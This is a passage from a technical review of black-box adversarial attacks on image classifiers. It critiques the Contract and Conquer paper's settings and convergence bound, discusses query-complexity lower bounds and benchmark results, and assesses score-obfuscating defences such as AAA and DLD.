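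Square Attack did stay within a fixed limit, which makes its 26 percent success rate against ViT-B on ImageNet surprising. In the same setting, Contract and Conquer found adversarial examples for all 100 images, at a mean distance of 0.144. If both attacks had a limit of 0.25, Square Attack failed on 74 images that had an adversarial example within it. In the comparison by Hong and colleagues, Square Attack fooled a ResNet-18 on every ImageNet photograph with a limit of only 0.1 and an average of 14 queries. ViT-B may be harder to attack this way, but poorly chosen settings could also explain much of the difference.

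Square Attack's distance of exactly 0.250 should not count against it either. The attack normally moves pixels all the way to its limit and does not search for a closer image once it has succeeded. Contract and Conquer uses its remaining queries to search for one.

### Conflicting settings

The March paper gives the initial radius δ as 0.125. That cannot be right for the label-only runs on ImageNet, because a search confined to that radius cannot produce a mean distance of 0.153. The May slides report the same results with δ = 0.250.

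The Square Attack results also support a limit of 0.250. The paper's list of settings gives the attack's limit as 32/255, or about 0.125, which would cap the l2 distance for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph at about 49. The reported means are 89 and 90, which are possible with a limit of 0.25 because it allows distances up to 97.

A similar calculation suggests that the transformer received enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Square Attack's mean l2 distance on CIFAR-10 is 13 for ResNet-50 and 92 for ViT-B. An original CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a limit of 0.25 on the change to each number keeps the l2 distance below 14. If the transformer's images were enlarged, the l2 distances for the two CIFAR-10 targets are not comparable.

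The query counts are harder to reconcile. For each attacked image x, Chistyakova and Pautov drew 10,000 images from separate data, chose the 299 closest to x and labeled them with the target model, which together with x gave an initial training set of 300. The algorithm in the March paper subtracts these 300 queries from the budget before the first iteration, but the version on the May slides does not.

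The March paper sets the budget at 300 queries for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and 500 in the other settings. The slides give 300 for all of CIFAR-10, but the averages of about 490 for ViT-B fit only the larger budget. An initial training set of 300 queries would use the entire ResNet-50 budget on CIFAR-10, yet the reported average is 291, so either the initial set was smaller in those runs or the count excluded it. If the count excluded it in every setting, the attack used about 590 queries per image for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and about 790 elsewhere, well above its competitors' limits.

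The training details are also incomplete. The paper says training the surrogate took 100 passes over the data, and the slides say up to 100. They give an average time of 17.3 seconds per image for the label-only attack on ResNet-50 and ImageNet. Completing twenty rounds of 100 passes over 300 photographs in that time would require processing about 35,000 photographs a second, far more than one graphics processor can normally process, so most of the training probably stopped much earlier. Neither document reports how well the surrogates fitted the target.

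### Too few iterations to test the bound

The attack as tested produces ten adversarial examples for the surrogate in each iteration, starting from ten random points around x. If the initial training set uses 300 of the 500 queries, 200 remain, enough for 20 iterations. If the initial queries don't count, all 500 are available, enough for 50. The theorem's bound for the constants used above is 1,078 iterations.

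Contraction has little effect in so few iterations. With t = 0.99, the permitted step can still be 82 percent of its original length after 20 contractions and 61 percent after 50. For the same constants, the March lemma requires the step to shrink to 0.4 percent.

No realistic choice of E and γ can bring the revised bound down to 20. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 2E limits E to at most 0.5. Even at E = 0.5, with t = 0.99 and δ = 0.25, γ would have to be about 0.012 or less. Each entry of S_j − F could then vary by at most 0.006 across the search region, so the surrogate would have to track the target almost perfectly everywhere from the start.

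The search restarts with a smaller δ after each success, so the average query counts are all within about 12 of the budget. They do not measure how many iterations the first success took, which is what the theorem bounds. Each restart also leaves fewer iterations for the next search.

The experiments do not support the slides' claim that the theory explains the 100 percent success rate, or their claim that contracting the search region explains the small distances. All the successes came long before the bound applies, and the restarts with a smaller δ could alone account for the small distances. The paper has no run without contraction to separate the effect of contraction from that of the restarts.

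The ten parallel candidates also differ from the sequence in the theorem, where each candidate lies close to the one before. The paper specifies a separate random starting point for each of the ten, but not which one becomes the centre of the next region.

A smaller contraction factor would allow a real test. With t = 0.67, E = 0.1 and γ = 100, the revised bound is exactly 20 iterations. An experimenter could use one candidate per iteration, stop at the first success and record the surrogate's margin and its fit to earlier candidates. With score access, they could also look for pairs of images between which S_j − F changes faster than γ allows.

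Such a test would need targets that the attack does not fool in the early rounds. Chistyakova and Pautov do not describe any of their targets as trained to resist attacks. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that models built to withstand strong white-box attacks also resist black-box attacks better, and that transfer depends heavily on whether the surrogate and the target are similarly robust. Attacks made with an ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate might fail against a robust target often enough for the contraction to matter.

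## What can be proved without a surrogate or convexity, and how many queries it takes

An attacker can guarantee success against a non-convex target without training a surrogate, either by assuming a limit on how fast the target's scores change and searching the whole region, or by assuming something about how inputs are distributed. Both approaches take far more queries than practical attacks use, and lower bounds show that for some targets no method can do much better.

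### Covering the search region with a grid

Suppose each of the target's class probabilities has a gradient bound γ in the l-infinity norm, as Contract and Conquer assumes for the surrogate. The search region is a cube with sides of length 2δ. The attacker divides it into smaller cubes with sides of length τ and queries the centre of each, so every image in the region is within τ/2 of a queried one.

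Now suppose the region contains an adversarial example where some wrong class leads the correct class by more than κ. Between that image and the nearest centre, the wrong class can lose at most γτ/2 and the correct class can gain at most γτ/2. If τ = κ/γ, the wrong class is still ahead at the centre, so the target misclassifies the centre too. The search therefore either finds an adversarial example or proves that the region contains none with a lead above κ. It takes at most

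⌈2δγ/κ⌉^d

queries, where d is the number of values in the image. The attacker needs only labels, and the guarantee holds with certainty.

In the four-pixel model, the score changes by at most 4 times the l-infinity distance. With δ = 0.05, cubes of side 0.05 give two positions per pixel, so there are 16 centres to query. One centre is x with every pixel darkened by 0.025, which the target labels "dark". For any target whose score has the same limit, these 16 queries find an adversarial example whenever the score falls below −0.1 somewhere in the region.

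The exponent d makes the method useless for ordinary images. With δ = 0.05, γ = 10 and κ = 0.1, the grid has 10 positions per value, so the search takes 100 queries for two values, 10,000 for four and 10^3072 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Even with only two positions per value, a CIFAR-10 image takes about 10^925 queries, and the search can miss any adversarial example with a lead of 0.5 or less.

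Scores let the attacker skip some of the grid. If the correct class leads by m at a queried image, the label cannot change within m/(2γ) of that image. In the four-pixel model with δ = 0.01, the safe radius around x is 0.02, so a single query is enough.

This shortcut stops working if the certified distance is even slightly too small. If the correct class never leads by more than 0.8 in the CIFAR-10 example, each query clears at most 0.04 in every direction. Any two corners of the search region differ by 0.1 in at least one value, so no query can clear both. The region has 2^3072 corners, so ruling out adversarial examples takes at least that many queries.

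### A hidden pocket defeats any faster search

No search that relies only on the gradient bound can avoid the exponential growth. Suppose one target gives the correct class a probability just above 0.5 throughout the search region and the remaining probability to one wrong class. A second target is identical except inside one small cube, where the wrong class leads by almost κ at the centre and this lead falls to zero before the cube's faces. The gradient bound allows this in a cube with sides of length κ/γ.

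In the CIFAR-10 example, the region holds 10^3072 cubes of this size, and the pocket could be in any of them. A query outside the pocket returns the same probabilities for both targets, so until an attacker hits the pocket, they learn only that it is not in the cubes already tried. If the pocket's position is random, N queries find it with probability at most N/10^3072.

No theorem can therefore promise success within a practical number of queries for every target with a given γ, even if it assumes that an adversarial example with a clear lead exists. Training a surrogate on the answers does not help, because they contain no information about the pocket. The bound of 550 iterations for Contract and Conquer holds only because it allows for the possibility that the attack on the surrogate fails.

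### Game-based verification

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) estimates the distance from x to the nearest adversarial example by using a grid of images that differ from x by a whole multiple of τ in every value. The paper proves that the nearest adversarial example on the grid is at most half a cell diagonal further from x than the true nearest one. Half a diagonal is τ/2 in the l-infinity norm and τ√d/2 in the l2 norm. For a CIFAR-10 image with τ = 0.01, the l2 figure is about 0.28.

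The theorem requires the margin at every grid point to be large enough to rule out a label change within half a cell. This condition is restrictive near a border. In the four-pixel model, it requires a score of at least 2τ at every "light" grid point. But the scores on the grid are 0.08 plus whole multiples of τ, so once the grid extends across the border, some "light" point has a score below τ. The theorem therefore never applies to this model when the grid contains an adversarial example, however fine the grid is. The weaker guarantee for adversarial examples with a lead above κ has no such condition.

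Wu and colleagues treat the search as a game rather than querying the whole grid. One player picks a group of pixels, and the other changes one value in that group by τ. The two players cooperate to find the nearest adversarial example. They compute an upper bound on the smallest distance with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries random sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones.

A second method, A* search, gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. It continues from the image with the lowest estimated total distance, which is the distance already travelled plus an estimate of the distance still needed to change the label. The attacker calculates this estimate from the margin and the gradient bound, so it never exceeds the true remaining distance. If the search has checked every sequence up to a given length without finding an adversarial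 example, none on the grid is closer than that length.

Wu and colleagues estimate that the tree of possible moves has about 50,000^100 (10^470) nodes for ImageNet photographs and 1,000^20 (10^60) for small images. These trees are smaller than the full grids because the sequences contain only about 100 and 20 moves. The running time is still exponential in the number of values.

In one test on a handwritten "4", the lower and upper bounds on the l2 distance to the nearest adversarial example were 0.012 and 2.84 after a few iterations. Each iteration of the A* search took minutes at first and could take hours later. In another test with a fixed number of iterations, the gap between the bounds widened as Wu and colleagues increased the number of pixel groups the players could change from 2 to 10. The lower bound also depends on a valid gradient bound for the target, which Wu and colleagues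 assume the user already has.

### Most random images are close to a misclassified one

The region of adversarial examples is hard to find because it fills a tiny share of the search region. But if the target model makes mistakes on a reasonable share of all inputs, concentration of measure can guarantee that most inputs are close to a mistake.

Consider images with 10,000 pixels, each black or white with equal probability. Suppose the target misclassifies an image when the image matches a secret pattern in at least 5,116 pixels. A random image matches in 5,000 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so the target is wrong about 1 percent of the time. About 99 percent of random images match in at least 4,884 pixels. Changing at most 232 pixels, or 2.3 percent, turns any of these into a misclassified image.

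Concentration of measure extends this to misclassified sets of any shape. Let r be the target's error rate and p the small share of inputs on which the attacker is willing to fail. If the values of the input are independent of each other, then all but a share p of random inputs have a misclassified input within a Hamming distance (the number of values that differ) of √(d·ln(1/(rp))), up to a constant factor.

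This shows only that the misclassified inputs exist. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) asked whether an attacker with limited computing power can find them. They gave a polynomial-time attack that assumes nothing about the classifier except its error rate.

The attacker goes through the values of x one at a time. Let P be the probability of a misclassification if the attacker keeps the values chosen so far and draws the remaining ones at random. P starts at r and ends at either 0 or 1. For each value, the attacker chooses one of three actions:

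1. If some setting would raise P by at least a threshold τ, the attacker uses the best one.
2. Otherwise, if the value in x would lower P by τ or more, the attacker replaces it with a setting that does not lower P.
3. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the value in x.

For example, suppose an image has three black-or-white pixels and the target misclassifies only the all-white image. P starts at 1/8. If x is black, white, black and τ is 0.1, the attacker makes the first pixel white, keeps the second white and makes the third white, which raises P to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1.

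Each replacement raises P by about τ on average compared with keeping the original value. Since P cannot exceed 1, the attacker makes about 1/τ replacements at most on average. The values that the attacker keeps move P up or down by less than τ each, and these small movements mostly cancel out. Over d values they add up to about τ√d. If that is well below r, P rarely falls to 0, so it almost always ends at 1. Choosing τ to balance these two effects gives an average of at most

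(2/r) · √(d · ln(2/p))

changed values.

For a photograph with d = 150,528, an error rate of 20 percent and p = 1 percent, the formula gives about 8,900 changed values, or 6 percent of the image. Lowering the error rate to 5 percent raises this to 24 percent of the image. For a CIFAR-10 image at the same 5 percent error rate, the formula gives about 5,100 changes, more than the 3,072 values in the image, so it guarantees nothing.

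*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed most of this dependence on the error rate. Its algorithm, MUCIO, measures each change by how much it multiplies P instead of how much it adds to P, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts as much as a rise from 40 to 80 percent. The number of changes is proportional to √(d·ln(1/(rp))), which is the best possible up to a constant factor. In the secret-pattern example with p = 1 percent and 10,000 pixels, the earlier formula gives 46,000 changes, while this square root is about 300.

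### Polynomial time can still mean a trillion queries

The attacker cannot calculate P directly and has to estimate it by querying the target on many random completions of the image. For the photograph with a 20 percent error rate, τ is about 0.00017. Estimating a probability of 20 percent with a standard error that small takes about 5.5 million samples. One estimate for each value in the photograph would therefore take over 800 billion queries, and the attack needs several estimates per value.

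The attacker also must know the correct label of every sample, because under the theorem an image is misclassified when the target's label differs from the correct one. For photographs, this could mean asking a person to label billions of random images.

Those samples would not look like photographs either. The theorem assumes that the values are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Drawing each pixel independently produces noise, and an attacker can infer little about a network's error rate on noise from its error rate on photographs. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) acknowledges that this line of work does not yet cover natural distributions such as images or voices. Etesami and colleagues extend their theorem to sequences in which each value depends on earlier ones. In that version, however, each change affects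 how the later values are drawn, so an attacker cannot use it to change some pixels of a particular photograph and keep the rest.

Hamming distance also corresponds poorly to the limits in earlier sections, because it counts how many values change but not by how much. A changed pixel can go from black to white, so the l-infinity distance can be 1, and the l2 distance for 8,900 changed values can reach about 94.

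Finally, the theorem covers random inputs, not a particular x, so a guarantee based on concentration can hold for most images but not all. In the secret-pattern example, an image that differs from the pattern in every pixel needs 5,116 changes. Such images are so rare that they barely affect the average, but an attacker who starts with one cannot succeed with a few hundred changes.

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* explores whether a defender could make adversarial examples too hard to compute even where they exist. It defines robustness as a game and calls a classifier computationally robust if no attacker from a given class wins much more often than some base rate. The attacks by Mahloujifar and his co-authors rule out this protection when an input's values are independent and changes are measured by Hamming distance, but not for every kind of input.

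### Why the attacker must query distant images

Etesami and colleagues also prove that some simpler attacks need exponentially many queries, including attacks that choose all their queries in advance and attacks that only query images close enough to x to be acceptable answers.

The secret pattern example shows why distance matters. Suppose x matches the pattern in 5,000 pixels and the attacker may change at most 250. The attacker does not know the pattern, so each change is as likely to lose a match as to gain one. The chance that 250 changes produce the net gain of 116 matches needed to change the answer is less than one in ten trillion. Until then, every query returns the same answer, and the attacker learns almost nothing about the pattern.

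An attacker who may query any image can draw random ones instead, and about one in a hundred is misclassified. Starting from one of these, the attacker changes pixels until one more change can flip the label. Changing another pixel then flips the label if and only if that pixel matches the pattern. About 10,000 queries reveal the whole pattern, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer recovered the weights of a linear filter. The attacker can then fool the target by changing 116 pixels of x.

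The Frank-Wolfe attack and Square Attack stay inside the search region, as does Contract and Conquer after its initial training set. For the targets in this lower bound, no attack that queries only nearby images can have a polynomial guarantee, although one that queries distant images can.

### The entropy of a decision boundary

The secret pattern is difficult because the attacker does not know which of many possible targets it faces. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) turns this idea into a general lower bound. The attacker in the paper has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the data distribution and the learning algorithm. Only the training set and any random choices made during training are secret.

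The attacker finishes making label-only queries, then commits to a rule that assigns a small perturbation to every possible input. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as the best possible rule for that classifier. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker succeed for 99 percent of training sets. This setup resembles an attack that trains a surrogate and then relies on transfer alone.

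Because the training set is random, the decision boundary is random too. The entropy of a random outcome is the sum, over all possible values, of each value's probability times the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability. It is a lower limit on the average number of yes-no questions needed to identify the outcome. If training could produce 1,024 equally likely boundaries, the entropy would be 10 bits.

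An attacker doesn't need to identify the boundary exactly, since one rule may work against many similar boundaries. Głuch and Urbanke therefore consider the rule that works against the largest share of possible classifiers. If that share is s, the attacker needs at least

log₂(0.99/s)

queries. A counting argument is enough to see why. With two classes, q queries have at most 2^q combinations of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Each rule works for at most a share s of the training sets. Together they cover at most 2^q · s, which has to reach 0.99.

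If the best single rule works for one training set in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The lower bound reaches 1,000 queries only if the rule works for a fraction of training sets below about 2^−1000. The bound is therefore large only when the boundary varies in very many independent ways.

### Two intervals and two spheres

Głuch and Urbanke apply the bound to two artificial tasks. In one, the data lie on two parallel intervals of length m in a plane, a distance z apart, with one class on each. The classifier gives each point the label of its nearest training example. With 2m training examples, each interval has on average one per unit of length.

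This classifier mislabels a point when a gap in the training examples on the point's own interval leaves the nearest example on the other interval. With z = 3, the gap must extend at least 3 units on both sides of the point. This happens for about 0.25 percent of points, so the classifier is very accurate. But the gaps are scattered along the intervals, and finding one gives almost no information about where the others are.

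Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries grows at least in proportion to m. The theorem covers perturbations of at most z/10 and an attacker who wants to cause nearly all the errors that the best rule could cause, rather than just half. They expect similar results in higher dimensions but do not prove them.

A classifier that separates the same data with a straight line is much easier to attack. Two binary searches find two points on the line, whatever the size of the training set. The number of queries therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the data.

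In the other task, the two classes lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in d dimensions. The classifier is a neural network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, so its boundary is an ellipsoid. Głuch and Urbanke cite an earlier experiment with 500 dimensions and a million training examples. The network's estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰, yet about half of all points were within 0.18 of a misclassified one.

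Rotating the spheres does not change the data, so the network's errors are equally likely to lie in any direction. Głuch and Urbanke study a simplified model in which the errors form a single round cap covering 1 percent of one sphere. A rule that pushes points in one direction works only if the cap lies in roughly that direction, and the share of such directions shrinks exponentially with d. Taking the logarithm gives a lower bound on the number of queries that is proportional to d, and they describe an attack that matches it. It is only a conjecture that the bound holds for the network itself. An ellipsoid has about d² parameters, so they expect about d² queries to be enough.

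Another of their theorems relates the number of queries to accuracy. If no point near the data is much more likely than average to be misclassified by a newly trained classifier, the attacker needs at least log₂(η/3e) queries. Here e is the ordinary error rate and η is the error rate under the best possible attack. For the spheres, with e = 10⁻²⁰ and η = 0.5, the bound is 64 queries. For an image classifier with an error rate of 20 percent, it is at most one query.

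In the task with two intervals, the number of queries required exceeds any fixed limit once the training set is large enough, so no fixed number works against every classifier. This result applies only to attackers who stop querying before they choose their perturbations. An attacker with one particular image can concentrate all queries around it. Głuch and Urbanke treat the number of queries needed for a given point as a separate question, and the guarantee in Contract and Conquer is for a given point.

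### How much one answer reveals

*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives a similar lower bound for attacks on large language models. The attacker wants to learn a hidden property of the model and can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. The minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the average information one answer leaks about the property.

To identify one of K equally likely possibilities with an error rate of at most ε, an attacker who learns I bits per query needs at least

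((1 − ε) · log₂K − 1) / I

queries. With K = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is 8 queries if each answer leaks one bit and about 800 if it leaks a hundredth of a bit. The same reasoning applies to image classifiers. A label from two classes can reveal at most one bit, and a label from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at most about 10.

The hidden pocket has 10^3072 possible positions, so identifying the right one takes about 10,200 bits. If each answer gave one bit, about 10,200 queries would be enough, which is fewer than the Frank-Wolfe attack used on average. But almost every query misses the pocket and rules out only one position, so its answer gives far less than one bit. A short search is possible only if the target's answers at correctly classified images indicate where the misclassified ones are, and a gradient bound alone does not guarantee this.

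## How measured success rates compare with the bounds

The lower bounds in the previous section come from targets whose mistakes are as hard to find as possible. Benchmarks test ordinary image classifiers, which attacks usually fool with far fewer queries than the convergence theorems require. The measured success rate depends on the distance limit, the target and how the experimenters calculate it.

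### Standard and adversarially trained networks

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) compared 13 label-only attacks, 16 score-based attacks and 30 attacks that rely on transfer alone. It tested the attacks that query the target on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The distance limit was 0.03 in the l-infinity norm or 3 in the l2 norm. Attacks could use up to 10,000 queries per image to produce any wrong label and up to 100,000 to produce a chosen one.

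Success rates depend heavily on the distance limit. When score-based attacks could change each pixel value by at most one of the 255 brightness steps, none succeeded on more than 31 percent of images. With a limit of 32 steps, one attack reached 79 percent and all the others reached 100 percent. A perfect score at a generous limit therefore doesn't distinguish good attacks from mediocre ones. Contract and Conquer's perfect scores came at a limit of about 64 steps, although with a much smaller query budget.

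Zheng and colleagues tested label-only attacks that had to produce a chosen label on defended ImageNet networks. Two of the networks had been adversarially trained, meaning that adversarial examples were added to their training data to make them harder to fool. RayS and another random search, SFA, succeeded on more than 70 percent of images against every defence. Three descendants of HopSkipJumpAttack reached about 40 percent. OPT and Sign-OPT, which both have convergence theorems, often failed on every image. The test used an l-infinity limit, which put these two at a disadvantage because they were designed to reduce l2 distance. Even so, a convergence theorem did not indicate a strong attack in this test.

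Adversarial training reduces the success of attacks that rely on transfer alone the most. BlackboxBench's *leaderboard cifar10* lists six transfer attacks that fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 49 to 69 percent of images and fooled an adversarially trained network on 4.3 to 4.5 percent. Using a surrogate with similar training recovers part of the loss. In *RobustBlack*, robust surrogates raised the success rate of one attack, BASES, from 1.26 to 12.55 percent against the most robust ImageNet models.

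Two benchmarks test attacks that combine surrogates with queries, but they use different baselines. Zheng and colleagues rank score-based attacks that use surrogates, such as MCG and PRGF, above all the score-based attacks that only query. *TransferBench* (2025) examines attacks that combine several surrogates, in 17 settings that include robust targets, and concludes that refining them with queries brings little or no benefit over transfer alone. Neither benchmark includes Contract and Conquer, so they don't show how much its retraining adds to a single transfer attempt.

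### Rankings that change with the network

Duwe, Münz and Hoos compared five label-only attacks on seven ImageNet networks in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, a WACV 2026 workshop paper. One of the five, DACES, is their own, so the study is not independent. DACES evolves a population of random perturbations, as does the older (1+1)-CMA-ES attack. CGBA searches along semicircles between x and the border, and Triangle Attack uses triangles for the same purpose.

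Each attack had 30,000 queries per image to minimize the l2 distance on 200 correctly classified images. Duwe and colleagues report the area under the curve of distance against queries. The table shows this area divided by 30,000, which is the average distance over the whole run.

| Target | DACES | HopSkipJumpAttack | CGBA | Triangle Attack | (1+1)-CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12.6 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
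| ResNet-101 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 14.5 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| VGG-16 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| ViT | 7.1 | 7.3 | 3.4 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 5.7 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 11.0 |
| ResNet-101, adversarially trained | 6.2 | 12.1 | 23.8 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 6.3 |

CGBA is the worst of the five attacks on both standard ResNets and the best on VGG-16 and ViT. Duwe and colleagues suggest that attacks designed for a particular border geometry do badly when the actual geometry is different. If so, the theorems' smoothness assumptions matter in practice too, and a test on one architecture is weak evidence about another.

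DACES has the best average on ImageNet. According to the abstract, it also has the best average on CIFAR-100, but in the paper's table CGBA is best there and DACES is third.

On the adversarially trained networks, DACES's average distances were 57 to 62 percent larger. But these networks take images of 299 by 299 pixels instead of 224 by 224, so the same change to every value produces an l2 distance 33 percent larger. After correcting for this, the increase is about 20 percent.

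The best attack also varies from image to image. The smallest perturbation that any of the five attacks found for each image has a mean distance of 1.44. Without DACES, the mean rises to 2.26.

### How the usual measures mislead

Average query counts usually cover only the successful runs, as in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. Suppose attack A fools the target on 60 of 100 images, using 200 queries on each. Attack B matches A on those 60 images and also fools the target on 30 harder ones, using 3,000 queries on each. B is clearly better, but its average is 1,133 queries and A's is 200. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the full budget, the averages become 2,020 for B and 4,120 for A.

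The median has the same weakness. Both attacks have a median of 200 queries, even though A fails on 40 images and B on 10.

To measure how hard a target is to attack, Zheng and colleagues divide the average number of queries by the success rate. In this example the ratio is 333 for A and about 1,260 for B, so the same target seems almost four times harder to attack with B, the better attack. Counting the queries spent on failures, however, A needs about 6,900 queries per success and B about 2,200. Their conclusion that ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resist attacks better than ResNet-50 is also supported by the success rates, which tended to be lower for attacks on these two networks.

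Median distance can also hide failures. Suppose two attacks are run on 100 images. The first reaches a distance of 1 on 51 images and a distance of 50 on the rest, while the second reaches a distance of 2 on every image. The first has the smaller median, but with δ = 3 it succeeds on only 51 images, while the second succeeds on all 100.

Plotting success rate against the number of queries, at a stated distance limit and with failures included, avoids these problems. The plot also shows whether an attack was still improving when the query budget ran out.

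### What 100 successes in 100 trials support

The formula used to calculate the guaranteed success probabilities of certifiable attacks also applies to a set of test images. If an attack succeeds on all 100 images in independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that it succeeds on at least 97 percent (0.05^(1/100)) of images of the same kind, with the same target and settings.

With 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, the bound is 99.7 percent. Raising it to 99.9 percent takes about 3,000 successes without a failure. With 98 successes in 100 trials, the bound is 93.8 percent. With 100 trials, a difference of two images between attacks could easily be due to chance.

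Duwe and colleagues ran DACES ten times on the same 200 images per network, using different random seeds. The repeated runs reduce the effect of the attack's randomness, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing so few images.

The bound describes a population and gives no guarantee for a particular new image. Suppose that 2 percent of images have no adversarial example within δ. A set of 100 random images contains none of these with probability 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so a measured success rate of 100 percent would not be surprising. But the attack will always fail on an image from that 2 percent, even if the attacker restarts it many times.

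Zheng and colleagues also found that overall success rates and query counts hardly changed across five different sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, though results for individual photographs of the same class varied widely.

### Defences that change the scores

Some defences leave the network unchanged and disturb the information an attacker receives. These defences violate the assumptions of the convergence theorems in different ways.

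Noise breaks the assumption that the same input always gets the same answer. Random Noise Defence (RND) adds a little noise to every input before the network sees it. RLS, a newer defence from 2026, multiplies the scores by a random factor. The attack in the Frank-Wolfe theorem estimates slopes using probes about 1.5 millionths from the current image. If noise shifts each reported margin by about 0.01, dividing the difference between two margins by such a small distance produces an error of about 4,700 in the slope. Reducing this error to 1 by averaging would take about 22 million repetitions of the same pair of queries. In practice, attackers use much longer probes.

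Averaging does still work in principle. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, criticise random defences because an attacker with enough queries can recover stable estimates. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, RND mainly increased the number of queries and lowered success rates only slightly, while adversarial training lowered success rates at a similar number of queries. (One of the benchmark's authors, Baoyuan Wu, also co-wrote the paper that introduced RND.)

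A second kind of defence always gives the same answer to the same input but makes the scores misleading. The linear version of AAA divides the margin into intervals and, within each, reports a margin that falls as the true margin rises. With intervals of length 6, it reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 1 as 5. An attacker who gets closer to the border sees the reported margin rise and turns back. The label never changes, so users lose no accuracy. A second version, AAA-sine, uses a smooth wave instead of straight pieces, so a convergence theorem can still apply to the reported margin. But the search then converges to a stationary point of the reported margin, which may be far from any stationary point of the true margin.

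*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) shows that attacks can adapt to AAA, and proposes a defence, DLD, that also removes smoothness. DLD cuts each interval into narrow bands. As the true margin rises, the reported margin rises in every other band and falls in the rest. With the paper's settings, DLD reports a true margin of 3.00 as 3.90 and a true margin of 3.05 as about 0.89. This jump means that no finite gradient bound γ holds for the reported scores.

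Fu and colleagues tested these defences with Square Attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They also tried three versions of the attack that respond differently to misleading scores. The table shows the percentage of images that two networks still classified correctly, first under the standard attack and then under whichever of the four versions lowered that percentage the most.

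| Defence | Assumption it breaks | WideResNet, standard | WideResNet, worst case | MaxViT-T, standard | MaxViT-T, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1.6 | 1.6 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| RND, stronger noise | fixed answers | 53.3 | 53.1 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| AAA-sine | informative scores | 52.4 | 36.8 | 70.5 | 56.3 |
| AAA-linear | informative scores, smoothness | 73.4 | 22.2 | 91.9 | 40.6 |
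| DLD | informative scores, smoothness | 72.3 | 60.9 | 91.0 | 81.4 |

On WideResNet, AAA-linear cuts the success rate of the standard attack from 98.4 to 26.6 percent, but an adapted attack reaches 77.8 percent. Against DLD, adaptation raises the success rate only from 27.7 to 39.1 percent. Adapting to a defence that isn't there can weaken the attack. On the undefended WideResNet, one adapted version left 58.1 percent of images correctly classified, compared with 1.6 percent for the standard attack.

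The results for RND probably overstate its effectiveness, because none of the adapted attacks averages the answers to repeated queries. The results for DLD come from its inventors, Fu and colleagues, who tested it against a single family of attacks. They justify this choice by citing BlackboxBench as evidence that Square Attack is the strongest score-based attack. But BlackboxBench ranks Square Attack first only among random searches and ranks MCG, which uses a surrogate model, first overall. In the BlackboxBench tests of defended networks, which did not include DLD, MCG lost only 10 to 15 percent of its success rate.

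### Theorems on the defender's side

DLD comes with a theorem of its own. It concerns a version that chooses between the two kinds of band at random, reporting the margin in its true direction with probability p. Suppose that the true margin at x is at least τ, the length of an interval, and that no single step of the attack changes any class score by as much as ε/2. The standard attack then succeeds with probability at most

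p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋,

even with unlimited queries, where the brackets mean rounding down. The attacker has to cross a whole interval in small steps, and the first step that lands on a reversed answer traps the search. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 1 in 2,048.

In the experiments, which used these values of p and τ, the standard attack still fooled the randomised WideResNet on 29.8 percent of images. Under the theorem, a success rate that high is possible only if ε is above 2. So for at least some of the images, either single steps changed the scores a lot or the margin at x was below 6. The theorem therefore does not explain the measured protection. It also covers only attackers who accept a new image if and only if its reported margin is lower.

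Javeri and colleagues propose a third way to reshape scores. Their defence changes the reported probabilities by a limited amount, keeps the winning label and tries to make the gradient of the reported margin point away from the true one. They claim to prove that this slows attacks based on gradient estimates. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the average squared length of the true gradient during such an attack, and this limit rises as the two gradients diverge. But a higher upper limit only permits slower convergence. Proving that convergence is slower would need a lower limit, and Fu and colleagues raise the same objection to the analysis of RND. When the defence distorts every answer, the theorem no longer limits the length of the true gradient.

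Defences that only reshape scores do not affect label-only attacks, because the labels stay the same. The guarantee for binary search and the repaired lemma for Contract and Conquer still hold, but the theorems for attacks that use scores do not. Adding noise to the input can change labels near the decision boundary, which breaks the guarantee for binary search but not the one for certifiable attacks.

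### Results without theorems, and theorems without tests

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues allows 10,000 queries, or one for every 15 values in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. In the worst case, multi-line search needs at least one query per value even when the flagged region is convex, and the Frank-Wolfe theorem calls for about 60 million samples for 20 iterations. The strongest attacks in the benchmark succeed, but no theorem covers a network of this kind at such a budget.

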